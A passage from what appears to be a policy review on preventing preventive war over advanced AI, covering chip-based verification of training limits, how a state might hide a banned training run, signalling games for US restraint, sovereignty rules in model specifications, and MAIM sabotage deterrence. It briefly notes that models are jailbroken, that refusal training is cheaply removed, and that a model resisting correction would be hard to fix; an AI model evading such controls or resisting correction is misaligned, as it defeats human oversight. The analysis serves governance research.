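Both countries would have to trust the hardware, and neither is likely to trust a processor the other designed alone. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Using two processors might raise the extra expense from 5 to 10 per cent.

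Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Suppose they took apart one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If somebody had tampered with 10,000, enough for a large secret training run, they would almost certainly find one. But copying a powerful model out of the protected system might require tampering with only one device, which the inspectors would miss 999 times out of 1,000. The system is therefore much better at preventing a large training run than a theft.

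Aarne and Petrie propose two ways to use this hardware to promote stability between states. A balance-of-power guarantee would aim to stop any country from getting too far ahead. For example, the chips could block any training run above an agreed size unless both sides had approved it. A sovereignty guarantee would protect countries' independence even if one of them took the lead. It might restrict the leader's chips to models that had passed tests showing that they refuse to help overthrow a foreign government.

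A balance-of-power guarantee looks easier to define, because a processor can count operations. A sovereignty guarantee needs a test of whether a model would threaten another country. That test has to anticipate every way of using the model, and a model that passed might behave differently afterwards. But a sovereignty guarantee would demand less of the leading country, which could keep its lead and most of the economic benefits. Either guarantee would have to account for the millions of existing chips that lack the extra processor.

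### How long a secret training run would take

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a government wants to carry one out in secret. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the smallest banned run would take about 29 days with 100,000 chips, about 290 days with 10,000, and nearly eight years with 1,000.

A cheat has to choose between a large, conspicuous site and a smaller one that takes longer to finish the run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used earlier for chips released in 2022, the site with 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts. The site with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts, which would make it much easier to disguise as an ordinary industrial building, but it would have to stay secret for most of a year. Hiding the run inside a declared data centre would not save much time if inspectors had power meters there,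 because the 93 per cent penalty for evasion would lengthen the run from 29 days to 56.

By the same arithmetic, a cap on training runs would give little warning if a country openly abandoned it. A one-gigawatt site with 700,000 chips could complete the banned run in about four days. Preparing the run and turning the model into military power would take longer. Still, a rival worried about a sudden withdrawal would want the agreement to limit the number of chips in one place, much as the 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment, or to use hardware that made large runs impossible.

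Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. The table shows how long it would take to match today's 10²⁶-operation model in secret if the computation needed fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, a rate chosen purely for illustration.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
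|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 3.5 months |

After three years, a cheat with 1,000 chips could reach in a few months a capability that would have taken almost eight years at the start. The training run would also be legal long before then, since it would use far fewer operations than the cap allows. To keep the same capability out of reach, the countries would have to lower the cap to about a twenty-seventh of its original level. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, and the rules would cover businesses and universities that nobody had meant to restrict.

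Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the assumed rate of progress, in less than two years developers would need less computation than that to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. Harack and colleagues try to allow for this by assuming that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, so they would inspect small sites as well as large ones. Such a limit is most useful if countries use the few years it gains to make AI safer or agree on something more durable.

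Countries could also restrict the research that produces better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check compliance, and acknowledges that studying this could also help people evade the rules. Research is harder to detect than a large training run, since a few people can test an idea with a small number of chips and keep the result in their heads. Verification would therefore rely more on whistleblowers and interviews than on meters.

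### Secrecy and inspection

Rival countries have often failed to agree on arms limits that would have saved both of them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn things that would help their own side in a war. When any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much, the countries cannot agree and keep arming. Katzke and Futerman apply this trade-off to superintelligence.

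An inspector at an American data centre might confirm that nobody was training a banned model, but might also learn which models the intelligence agencies use and how to sabotage them. Iran raised a similar worry about letting inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this trade-off is especially bad for AI. Its severity depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are similar, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the military. Nuclear inspections were acceptable partly because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI's military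 and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is deeply built into both sectors, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control and think that an AI version of the IAEA would fail.

One proposal is for leading countries and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a detectable marker. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart, although the governments had made these choices for other reasons. Companies might join an AI cartel to win government contracts or keep access to important markets.

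The cartel would do little to reduce the fear that drives preventive war, because a commercial laboratory could automate its research and gain a huge lead without building anything that looked military. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, so their proposal applies to a world where that fear is already much weaker.

Katzke and Futerman accept that countries could not control AI in general, but think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on a technology that did not yet exist. Inspections could therefore concentrate on a few sites, and countries could keep military computing at other sites. This argument is good if superintelligence requires a separate, enormous project. It is weaker if companies reach superintelligence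 by improving their commercial models a little each year, since the largest data centres would then be part of the ordinary economy. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also become harder if training could be spread over many sites or needed much less computation.

Another reply is to let machines do the inspecting. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of countries or companies. The longer survey by Harack and colleagues describes how this could work:

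1. While a data centre runs, its chips or network equipment produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and software. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if somebody changed them.
2. The country sends the full records, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the records match the codes, and then test whether the work broke the rules. The other country can add secret tests of its own.
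4. Only the result leaves the building.

If this worked perfectly, a country could prove that it had complied without revealing anything else, and the trade-off would disappear. Some leading chips can already produce such codes. For other chips, engineers would have to design new network devices and find out what they cost. The neutral data centre would also be a prime target for spies, because it would hold both countries' most valuable secrets. The codes can only verify what a country says about a declared site. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would still depend on chip registers, informants and intelligence.

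The trade-off between verification and secrecy can change with the danger as well as with technology. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments would accept some loss of secrecy if they thought a race might destroy them. But the same fear would make each government more worried about what an inspector might learn.

### The debate about slowing down in late 2026

AI companies have become more willing to talk about slowing down together but less willing to promise to do so alone. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman agreed. These positions are compatible and fit a trust dilemma, in which a company holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. A sceptic could answer that a company gives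 up nothing by calling for a joint slowdown when none is in sight.

Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, but there is no international limit yet for them to check. And Amodei's proposal would leave the United States ahead, because American companies would slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

Neither government has announced a limit on development, and the "joint guardrails" that President Trump mentioned in November remain undefined. Chinese officials would probably be as wary of an American proposal for a limit as they were of American concerns at the Geneva talks. In Beijing's view, Washington already restricts China's AI by limiting its access to chips, so a further limit on both countries could look like a request to accept second place permanently.

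The design of the limit could make this objection stronger or weaker. A freeze, under which each country stopped where it was, would preserve an American lead of perhaps seven months for as long as the agreement lasted. A common ceiling at the level of the best American models would let China catch up but let neither country go further. China should prefer the ceiling, and American officials who want to keep their lead should prefer the freeze. A ceiling slightly above the current American level might appeal to both, since American companies could keep advancing for a while and China would know that the gap could grow only so far. But the two governments would have to agree on how to measure a model's ability, and existing tests give very different estimates of the gap.

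Verification could make either arrangement easier to accept. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo argues that it would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other, and calls for governments to support the technology. This is probably right for governments that want a slowdown but fear being cheated. Verification would not persuade an American president to slow down if he believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall, because he would want to race even if he knew China was holding back.

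Governments could prepare to verify limits on AI without first agreeing to slow down. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking advanced chips, keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment and support open work on verification tools. Baker and colleagues suggest trial schemes in which companies volunteer and experts try to cheat. These steps would be a small burden compared with a pause, but they would need to begin years before an agreement. Without them, if both governments suddenly decided to accept limits after a frightening breakthrough, they would have to rely on spies, informants and visits to data centres where nobody could check what the chips were doing.

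## Commitments not to exploit an AI advantage

The leading state in AI could commit never to use a decisive advantage to threaten another state's survival. Unlike limits on development, this commitment would leave it free to gain the advantage. The United States could make the commitment without slowing its companies or waiting for China to sign a treaty. But the commitment would have to hold after the United States gained the advantage, when it would be easy to break.

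Patell and Guest explain in much more detail than earlier proposals from CSIS and RAND how to make a promise not to exploit an AI advantage believable. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid a preventive war, not that it is the best one. They ask the United States for a narrow commitment not to end another country's existence as an independent state. It could still use AI to grow richer, outcompete Chinese companies and strengthen its armed forces.

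### Why a sincere promise might not last

A promise made today has to bind a country that may be far more powerful when the time comes to keep it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A $1 trillion deposit to back the promise is about 3 per cent of annual US output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be 0.3 per cent. Disapproval from other countries would also matter less to a state that no longer needed their help.

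Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may stay in office and become more ambitious once domination looks easy. No official has ever held this kind of power, so even a long record of moderation is a poor guide to how anyone would use it.

Libya illustrates the second problem. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme, he repeatedly sought and received American assurances that Washington would not press for his removal. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021) think the assurances helped secure the deal, but that the United States arguably broke them later. They also describe how Otto von Bismarck, after defeating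 Austria and France, took no Austrian territory and signed treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors undid his work.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Words alone are weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government would say the same things. A state can make its promise more convincing by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, to back it. Fearon (1997) described two ways to do this, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more. The four differ in when the state takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

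| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Spending on research into making AI obey rules |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Funding the same research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

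Real actions often combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Construction is a sunk cost, and maintenance is an instalment cost.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest compare the four signals in a game between a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage, here the United States, and a frightened rival. It has three steps:

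1. The American government is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival does not. It chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c and end the game.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate the rival.

If the United States dominates the rival, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c, and an aggressive American government gains V_D. The table gives the payoffs for an aggressive government. A restrained government gains nothing from domination, so its table is the same with V_D equal to zero.

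| Signal | If the rival starts a war | If the United States dominates | If the United States holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

Suppose war costs each side 5, domination costs the rival 9, and an aggressive government values domination at 20. The rival threatens to attack unless the United States pays a sunk cost. A restrained government would pay up to 5, the cost of war. An aggressive government would pay up to 25, because it would avoid war and gain domination. If the sunk cost is 4, both would pay, so the rival can't tell which one it faces. Raising it to between 5 and 25 makes matters worse, because only the aggressive government would still pay.

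Instalments fail for the same reason. If the United States had to pay 4 after the breakthrough whatever it did, the payoffs would again be −4 and 16. An aggressive government would still dominate its rival, because holding back would not save it any money.

Tying hands can work because the government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty of 15, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait for its advantage and then dominate its rival, gaining 5. With a penalty of 25, it would lose 5 by dominating, so it would hold back. The penalty has to be at least V_D, which is 20 here. Even with a penalty that large, both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival cannot tell from it which kind it faces. The promise reassures the rival because the penalty gives even an aggressive government a reason to hold back.

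A reducible cost has to be just as large. If the United States had deposited 25, an aggressive US government would gain 20 from domination but lose the 25, so it would hold back. But in Patell and Guest's version, the United States also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway. It would then lose 30 in a war instead of 5, so it would want to be confident that the deposit would prevent an attack before making it.

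An aggressive government would reveal itself only in the unusual case where it preferred an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that the rival would catch up. If it would lose 6 by holding back but only 5 by going to war, and the penalty for domination was above 25, it would refuse to make the promise and accept the war. The signal would identify the government as aggressive but would not prevent the war.

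### What the game assumes

Restraint would probably be easier than the game suggests, because both sides in the game are certain that the American advantage will arrive. The game also focuses on a rival that attacks whenever it sees no signal. A rival with more doubts might not need complete reassurance.

With these numbers, the rival attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 56 per cent, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and an 80 per cent chance that an American government with the advantage would use it to dominate. The overall chance is 64 per cent, so it attacks. If American pledges and laws lowered the second figure only to 65 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 52 per cent and the rival would wait, even though it still thought that the United States would probably use the advantage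 to dominate. If it put the chance of the United States gaining the advantage below 56 per cent, it would wait even without any pledge.

Patell and Guest's main conclusion is that several imperfect measures together may be enough to keep rivals from attacking. No promise that is practical today is likely to fully reassure rivals who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them, but real governments will be much less sure.

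Patell and Guest also consider a restrained government that may turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. The rival then waits only if the chance of this change is at most c/V_B, again 56 per cent. They apply this limit to promises backed by a penalty, but a penalty of 25 would also deter a government that turned aggressive later, provided domination was still worth only 20 to it. The limit applies when a promise only shows what the current leaders want, or when their successors value domination at more than the penalty.

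In another respect the game is too optimistic, because it subtracts the penalty automatically. In reality, somebody would have to impose it on a state with overwhelming power, and most of the proposed measures depend on who that would be.

### Pledges, laws and oversight

The simplest measure is a public pledge by the United States never to use AI against another country's sovereignty. Anyone could point out a violation, but only voters and other governments could punish it. American voters might not mind if a president broke a promise to an adversary and the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, which matters little to a state that can impose its will on them. Patell and Guest think the United States would still have some reason to keep the pledge, since it might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling the world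 by force. But they think this is probably not enough to make a pledge credible by itself.

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Another promise in similar words would add little, but regular diplomacy could help more because each new government would have to repeat the pledge and American officials could find out whether their rivals believed it. A rival might also look at who holds power in Washington, so Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials whose careers show respect for sovereignty.

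Stronger control by Congress would make it harder for a president to exploit an AI advantage alone. Recent presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval, on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A law could require presidents to consult Congress before using force against another state. It would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. An earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

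Covert action is another gap. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees in Congress before a covert operation begins, but can tell only eight senior members instead, or delay the notice and explain the delay later. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a firm deadline for notice and informing more committees. Chinese officials could read the new law but could not check whether the president was obeying it, because the briefings would be secret. Congress, once informed, might also approve of the attack.

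The weapons that would most worry a rival might be developed in Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can currently limit information about some of these programs to a handful of members of Congress and staff. Patell and Guest propose ending this restriction for weapons developed with AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Congress could verify that the restriction had ended, but a foreign government would have to trust Congress. The announcement could also backfire by suggesting that the United States would soon have something worth hiding.

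### Experiments on broken promises

Pledges depend heavily on reputation. To test how much it matters, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 American adults in March 2018. They asked them to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Each also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or that it had pressed for more.

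Respondents then judged, on a five-point scale, whether China would still challenge American forces in the region if the United States gave in. Confidence in China's restraint was 0.34 points higher if China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, and 0.18 points lower if it was the stronger power. A good record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. There was no sign that a good record helped less when China was stronger. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment tested an advantage around a few islands, which is far smaller than the ability to dominate every rival.

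In that experiment, China's bad reputation came from more aggressive behaviour, so respondents may have been reacting to the behaviour rather than the broken promise. Takei (2025) separated the two in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan, and half of them also read that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. Among those who read about China, this lowered belief in its future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and reduced the share who thought they would probably believe such promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the score fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-point drop in the share was not statistically significant.

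Americans therefore seem to punish rivals more than allies for breaking their word. If other countries do the same, breaking a promise to China would hurt America's reputation least among its allies, whose good opinion it values most. Takei also found much weaker effects on other measures, such as willingness to work with the offending government. He thinks reputation could be a reliable source of reassurance, but leaves open whether the damage from breaking a promise makes people believe the promise.

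The evidence on voters is mixed. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that American respondents disapproved of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, but Takei reports that he and a colleague tried to replicate this result and failed.

Quek tested all four kinds of signal and found that each made a country more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs also helped when the cost was low. These results suggest that deposits deserve more attention, and that people may find sunk costs more convincing than the game implies they should. However, Quek's examples mainly concern threats, and carrying out a threat does not usually give a country control of the world. The respondents were a national sample of American adults, according to the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. None of these experiments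 measured how Chinese officials judge American promises.

### Rules built into AI systems

An AI company usually writes a model specification, a document describing how it wants its model to behave, and trains the model to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into these documents. A model that followed the rule would refuse to help plan the conquest of another country.

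The modest version of this is another pledge, which the government could make harder to drop by requiring a public process for changing the rule, auditing any removal and limiting access to models without the rule. The ambitious version would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes domination impossible instead of relying on others to punish the United States afterwards. The rival would then not have to worry about who won the next election.

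Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A rival would also have to confirm that every known American model followed the rule and that no secret ones existed. This would require the inspection methods described earlier for limits on development, so restraint would lose one of its main attractions.

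Even a model that always refused to help with conquest could invent a material or a drone that generals later used for conquest. Blocking all research with possible military uses would mean giving up much of what makes AI valuable. The model might also help design a successor without the rule against helping with conquest. Engineers could try to make each model refuse to build such a successor, but the system would then deliberately resist correction, and they might be unable to fix a mistake in the original rule.

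### Forfeits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms that could impose larger costs or physically prevent an attack. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today, and consider them only for a future in which preventive war looked like a serious danger.

The first is a forfeit, which applies the idea of a reducible cost. If the United States deposited money and recovered it on a fixed date, it could attack once it had the money back. Computing power avoids this problem because the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

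Chinese officials could check this commitment more directly than most, by visiting the site and counting the chips. It would be harder for them to estimate how many chips the United States had elsewhere, and therefore how much losing these would matter to it. American forces might capture the site, though they would have to do so at the same time as they attacked the rival. The forfeit could also come too late, because the United States might no longer need the chips once AI had designed the weapons that made domination possible. The host would also have to be willing to punish the strongest country in the world, and be honest enough not to take the chips for itself.

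Defensive-only weapons, or "active shields", would contain locks that prevented their use in a first strike. The United States already fits nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals, not the government. A rival would need to inspect the new weapons and confirm that nobody had altered them and that they made up most of the American arsenal. The locks would also have to detect attacks correctly, even if the United States faked one to release its weapons or an enemy hid one to keep them locked.

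A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace. Patell and Guest point out that detecting a location is much easier than detecting aggression. But a missile that can never enter Chinese airspace cannot retaliate against China, and a lock that opened after a Chinese attack would still have to detect aggression. Defensive weapons are not always reassuring either. If the United States attacked China with other weapons, a missile defence that never fires first could still stop the few Chinese missiles that survived.

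Automatic penalties would lock or destroy valuable American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. The closest precedent is the provision in the 2015 Iran agreement that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That provision relied on governments and banks to apply the sanctions, whereas the automatic penalties would take effect without anybody's consent.

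The rival would need to inspect the switch and its sensors, and the United States would need to be sure that nobody could trigger the switch falsely. An enemy that could fake evidence of an American attack could shut down American defences just before attacking. If engineers added a way to cancel a false alarm, an aggressive government could use it to escape the penalty. Such a government could also build new data centres without the switch.

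### Promising to share the gains

A state might have less reason to launch a preventive attack if it expected to benefit from its rival's success. Patell and Guest briefly suggest that China would also gain if the United States used AI to eradicate diseases, and that American diplomats could stress such uses. Tan's proposal to share the benefits of AGI, described earlier, goes much further, since it might require giving the losing state nearly half of them.

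A promise to share benefits later has the same problem as a promise not to dominate. Only a government that did not intend to dominate the rival would keep it, so the more the rival fears domination, the less the promise is worth to it. Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that the rival sees a 60 per cent chance of domination. Its expected loss from waiting is 5.4, slightly more than from a war. If the United States promised it benefits worth 1 as long as peace lasted, the rival would see a 40 per cent chance of receiving them, which is just enough to make it wait. If it saw an 80 per cent chance of domination, the promised benefits would have to be worth 11, more than everything it feared losing.

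Payments could start well before the breakthrough, giving the rival time to see whether they continued. But an aggressive government would keep paying until it had its advantage and then stop, for the same reason that it would pay a sunk cost.

Sharing avoids the problem only if the United States hands over things it cannot take back. Chips in Chinese data centres and copies of a model's weights would qualify, but they would also help China catch up. Sharing them would therefore reduce the danger mainly by shrinking the American lead, and Washington would have to reverse its chip export controls. New medicines would be much safer to share, and China would keep the knowledge of how to make them whatever happened later. Sharing medicines would do little to calm leaders who feared losing their country's independence, though it could ease the milder fear of falling behind economically.

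### Whether restraint is a concession

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, in reply to the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They reason that even a war the United States won would be extremely damaging, so restraint makes sense as long as it values avoiding that war more than keeping the option of destroying its rivals. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

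Research on threats strengthens their reply. A threat changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival expects to escape punishment by complying. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Watson Institute, 2024) describes the political scientist Reid Pauly's work on this "assurance dilemma" in the Iranian nuclear negotiations. Cebul and colleagues argue that American threats often fail because the United States is so strong that its targets expect further demands even if they give in. The American advance into North Korea in October 1950 convinced Mao Zedong that the United States had aggressive aims, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. If Washington threatened to retaliate for an attack on American data centres, the threat would likewise work only if Beijing thought it would be safe without attacking.

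The reply is less convincing for the most burdensome measures. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of a preventive war to be low, and a government that agreed with them would have little reason to put its military data centres under the control of an automatic switch. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States had shown it could bind itself, rivals might press it to accept other limits unrelated to their survival. Pledges, consultation with Congress and rules in model specifications are easier to defend, because they would impose little burden even if the danger turned out to be small.

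### What a Chinese promise would require

Patell and Guest cover only American commitments and leave other countries for future research. China is behind, so it would give up little today by promising not to abuse an advantage. American officials would care much more about such a promise if they came to fear a surprise Chinese breakthrough, the situation in which Stokes wants Washington to study military strikes.

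Several of the American measures would not transfer easily to China. Its legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party, so a law requiring the legislature's approval for an attack would offer little reassurance. Chinese journalists and voters could not punish Xi Jinping for breaking his word. Xi faces no term limit, so his intentions may matter for longer than an American president's. But outsiders know little about who might succeed him or what that person would want.

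Beijing would therefore have to rely more on measures that foreigners could check for themselves. It could keep chips in a country that Washington trusted. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so losing them would hurt more, but Beijing would also be reluctant to send them abroad. Foreigners can already download many Chinese models and test whether they refuse to help attack another country, but they would learn nothing from this about models that the Chinese military kept to itself.

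Beijing could also build a reputation by keeping smaller promises. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, one kept agreement with Vietnam made Americans more confident in China's restraint. Using the new channel for AI incidents promptly and honestly might have a similar effect. But China has spent two decades promising a peaceful rise while expanding its armed forces, and Takei's results suggest that Americans who notice the contrast will discount its future promises.

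The two governments would also struggle to agree on the wording. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could sign a promise never to threaten another state's survival and still claim the right to use AI to conquer the island. American officials would probably insist that the promise cover Taiwan, and Chinese officials would probably refuse. China might also object that an American pledge to respect its independence as a state would not necessarily protect the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese leaders may care about that at least as much, but an American president would find it very hard to promise.

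## Threats of sabotage and resilience as alternatives to reassurance

A promise of restraint works only if the rival believes it, at least in part. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that any great power would. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Some strategists therefore look for ways to keep the peace without trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that could bring overwhelming power. Several RAND researchers instead propose making countries harder to cripple, so that an attack would achieve little and falling behind would be less dangerous.

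### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will prepare such attacks whatever anyone recommends, so they advise on how to make the attacks more predictable and, eventually, unnecessary.

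The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither Cold War superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation punishes a state for an attack it has already made, whereas MAIM's saboteurs would try to stop a project before it succeeded. Theorists call the first deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial.

The proposed attacks escalate in steps, which gives the target several chances to back down. A state would start with covert interference in a training run and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack.

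In the bargaining model, MAIM lowers the chance of a ruinous shift in power, as an agreed limit on development would. But each state would enforce the limit on its rival by force, without waiting for an agreement. This can keep the peace only if four premises hold:

1. Each state can see how far its rival has progressed.
2. Both states understand which activity would trigger sabotage.
3. Sabotage would stop the project, or delay it for long enough to make it a bad investment.
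4. The victim would back down instead of hitting back harder.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, challenged each of these in a critique published in 2025.

### Seeing the line before a rival crosses it

Hendrycks's main example of a line that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers. He thinks this would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time.

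*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several reasons to doubt that the line would work. It comes so late that a rival would have almost no room for error. Companies will probably approach it gradually, with each model taking over a little more of the research, so no single step will look worth a war. Training a model for ordinary programming is also likely to make it better at AI research. Even its developers cannot reliably predict its abilities, and they can extend them after training by giving it better tools.

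A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. It is hard because satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing.

Poor observation can cause false alarms as well as missed warnings. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the line in a given year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect 90 per cent of real crossings, but would report a crossing in 5 per cent of the years without one. Only 27 per cent of the agency's alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not crossed the line.

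Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line over AI and make it clearer through regular talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show that the line had been crossed.

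The comparison with the power grid is less reassuring than it looks, because AI companies profit from moving towards automated research and do so every year. No foreign company makes money by edging closer to a blackout in the United States, so states can easily stay far from that line. A vague line works badly when people have good commercial reasons to be near it and sincerely believe they have not reached it.

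Abecassis would therefore set the trigger much earlier, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of them in one place. Outsiders can monitor both more easily, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of AI for longer. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that fully automated research might be too late a trigger. They think inspections, once in place, would let states agree on earlier triggers.

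### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference quickly and could then return to a copy saved before the attack. Malicious software that destroyed hardware would do more lasting harm, but it would have to work against different kinds of chips run by different companies. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Operators who saw an attack spreading could turn off the power.

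He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. Both teams usually continued more slowly, and he has yet to see an exercise in which even physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, and the results depend on the organisers' assumptions about the damage. But they fit the history of attacks on nuclear programmes, which usually caused delays without ending the target's ambitions.

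Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are more fragile than this. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security. Powerful states could also cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

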